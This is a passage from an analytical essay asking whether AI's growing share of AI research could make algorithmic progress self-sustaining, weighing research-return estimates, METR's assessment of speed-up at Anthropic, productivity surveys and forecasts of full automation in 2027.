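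A horizon of 27 hours is longer than any task Tadepalli used to estimate capability, so the claim that each further doubling automates 60 percent of the remaining work is an extrapolation.

### How much each gain in capability must help

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up the research behind the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of the computing power used in training added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add as much.

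By one estimate, efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency also double research effort, which is about 15 percent more effort per point.

One estimate is that AI raises productivity by 9 percent for each point that a model's score increases. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers, but by 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 percent, roughly half the increase required for the feedback loop.

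The survey answers are probably too high. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. A given percentage rise in staff productivity also raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because research depends on computing too. The true average is therefore probably below 9 percent.

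But an average over 16 points can hide a rapid rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends on the rate of efficiency growth, which is disputed. It would be about 42 percent if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, but only 7 percent if it grew 10-fold, and the 9 percent estimate would already exceed that. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, the return to research would be lower than 1.

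### The speed-up at Anthropic

Progress inside AI companies is a more direct check than surveys. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify METR's conclusions.

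Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

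These figures allow a rough comparison with the 15 percent threshold. Eighty percent of a 0.9-fold increase means that AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress and was the only part that AI sped up, software research became about 2.4 times as fast. Over the same 16 points of capability, that averages about 6 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The dates and indices do not match exactly, and this estimate is also an average, but it supports the view that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

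Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), interprets the assessment more dramatically and emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an imminent slowdown, but Anthropic was using more and more AI labour during that year, which can hide a large β for a while. To estimate r for software alone, METR would have to measure that increase in labour and remove the effect of additional computing.

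AI's role in AI research is expanding quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. These reports address how much of the research AI can do, but not how much harder the next improvement will be to find.

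### Why the two 2026 calibrations differ

Tadepalli's even split is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak. Both studies put the return to research close to 1, but they make different assumptions about how much research effort increases when software improves. In Tadepalli's efficiency condition, doubling efficiency eventually doubles research effort, because AI ends up doing nearly all the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency currently adds no more than about half, because people and computing for experiments still contribute so much.

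The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today but become self-sustaining later, with no change in r, as AI takes over more of the work. But if the true r were 0.8, even complete automation would not produce a self-sustaining acceleration in software. Both studies estimate r near 1, but their agreement is not strong confirmation because they rely on several of the same estimates of efficiency and staff growth.

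### Acceleration in narrow skills

AI research could accelerate without speeding up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so software efficiency could improve faster and faster while AI made ordinary progress at tasks such as managing a building site.

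This could happen because programs can quickly check whether a new training algorithm is faster, much as they can check a proof. In biology or management, useful feedback is slower and more expensive to get, so a shortage of data might hold back broad capabilities even if algorithms kept improving. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with broad tasks too.

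The available measurements mostly cover narrow capabilities. METR scores its tasks from 0 to 16 for how closely they resemble messy real-world work. The tasks Tadepalli uses average 3.2, and none scores above 8. An acceleration in AI performance on these tasks would be good evidence of faster AI research but much weaker evidence of faster TFP growth, which depends on tasks that are harder to check.

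### Forecasts of full automation

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions for AI progress much earlier. The forecasters who wrote the update all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's median date for a less demanding milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

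The group's main new evidence was an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company. The group has also used METR's time horizons in its model to judge how much effective computing power automated coding requires. The forecast is therefore mainly about when AI will be able to do the research. It contains no new measurement of the return to research, and full automation in 2027 would be consistent with an r above or below 1.

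Automation could have a large effect even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8, with λ = 1 and β = 1.25, and automation suddenly increases research effort tenfold. Efficiency then grows ten times as fast at first and slows as improvements get harder to find. By the time growth has fallen back to its original rate, efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, if physical limits allow that much improvement. That increase would take about four years, compared with ten years at the recent pace.
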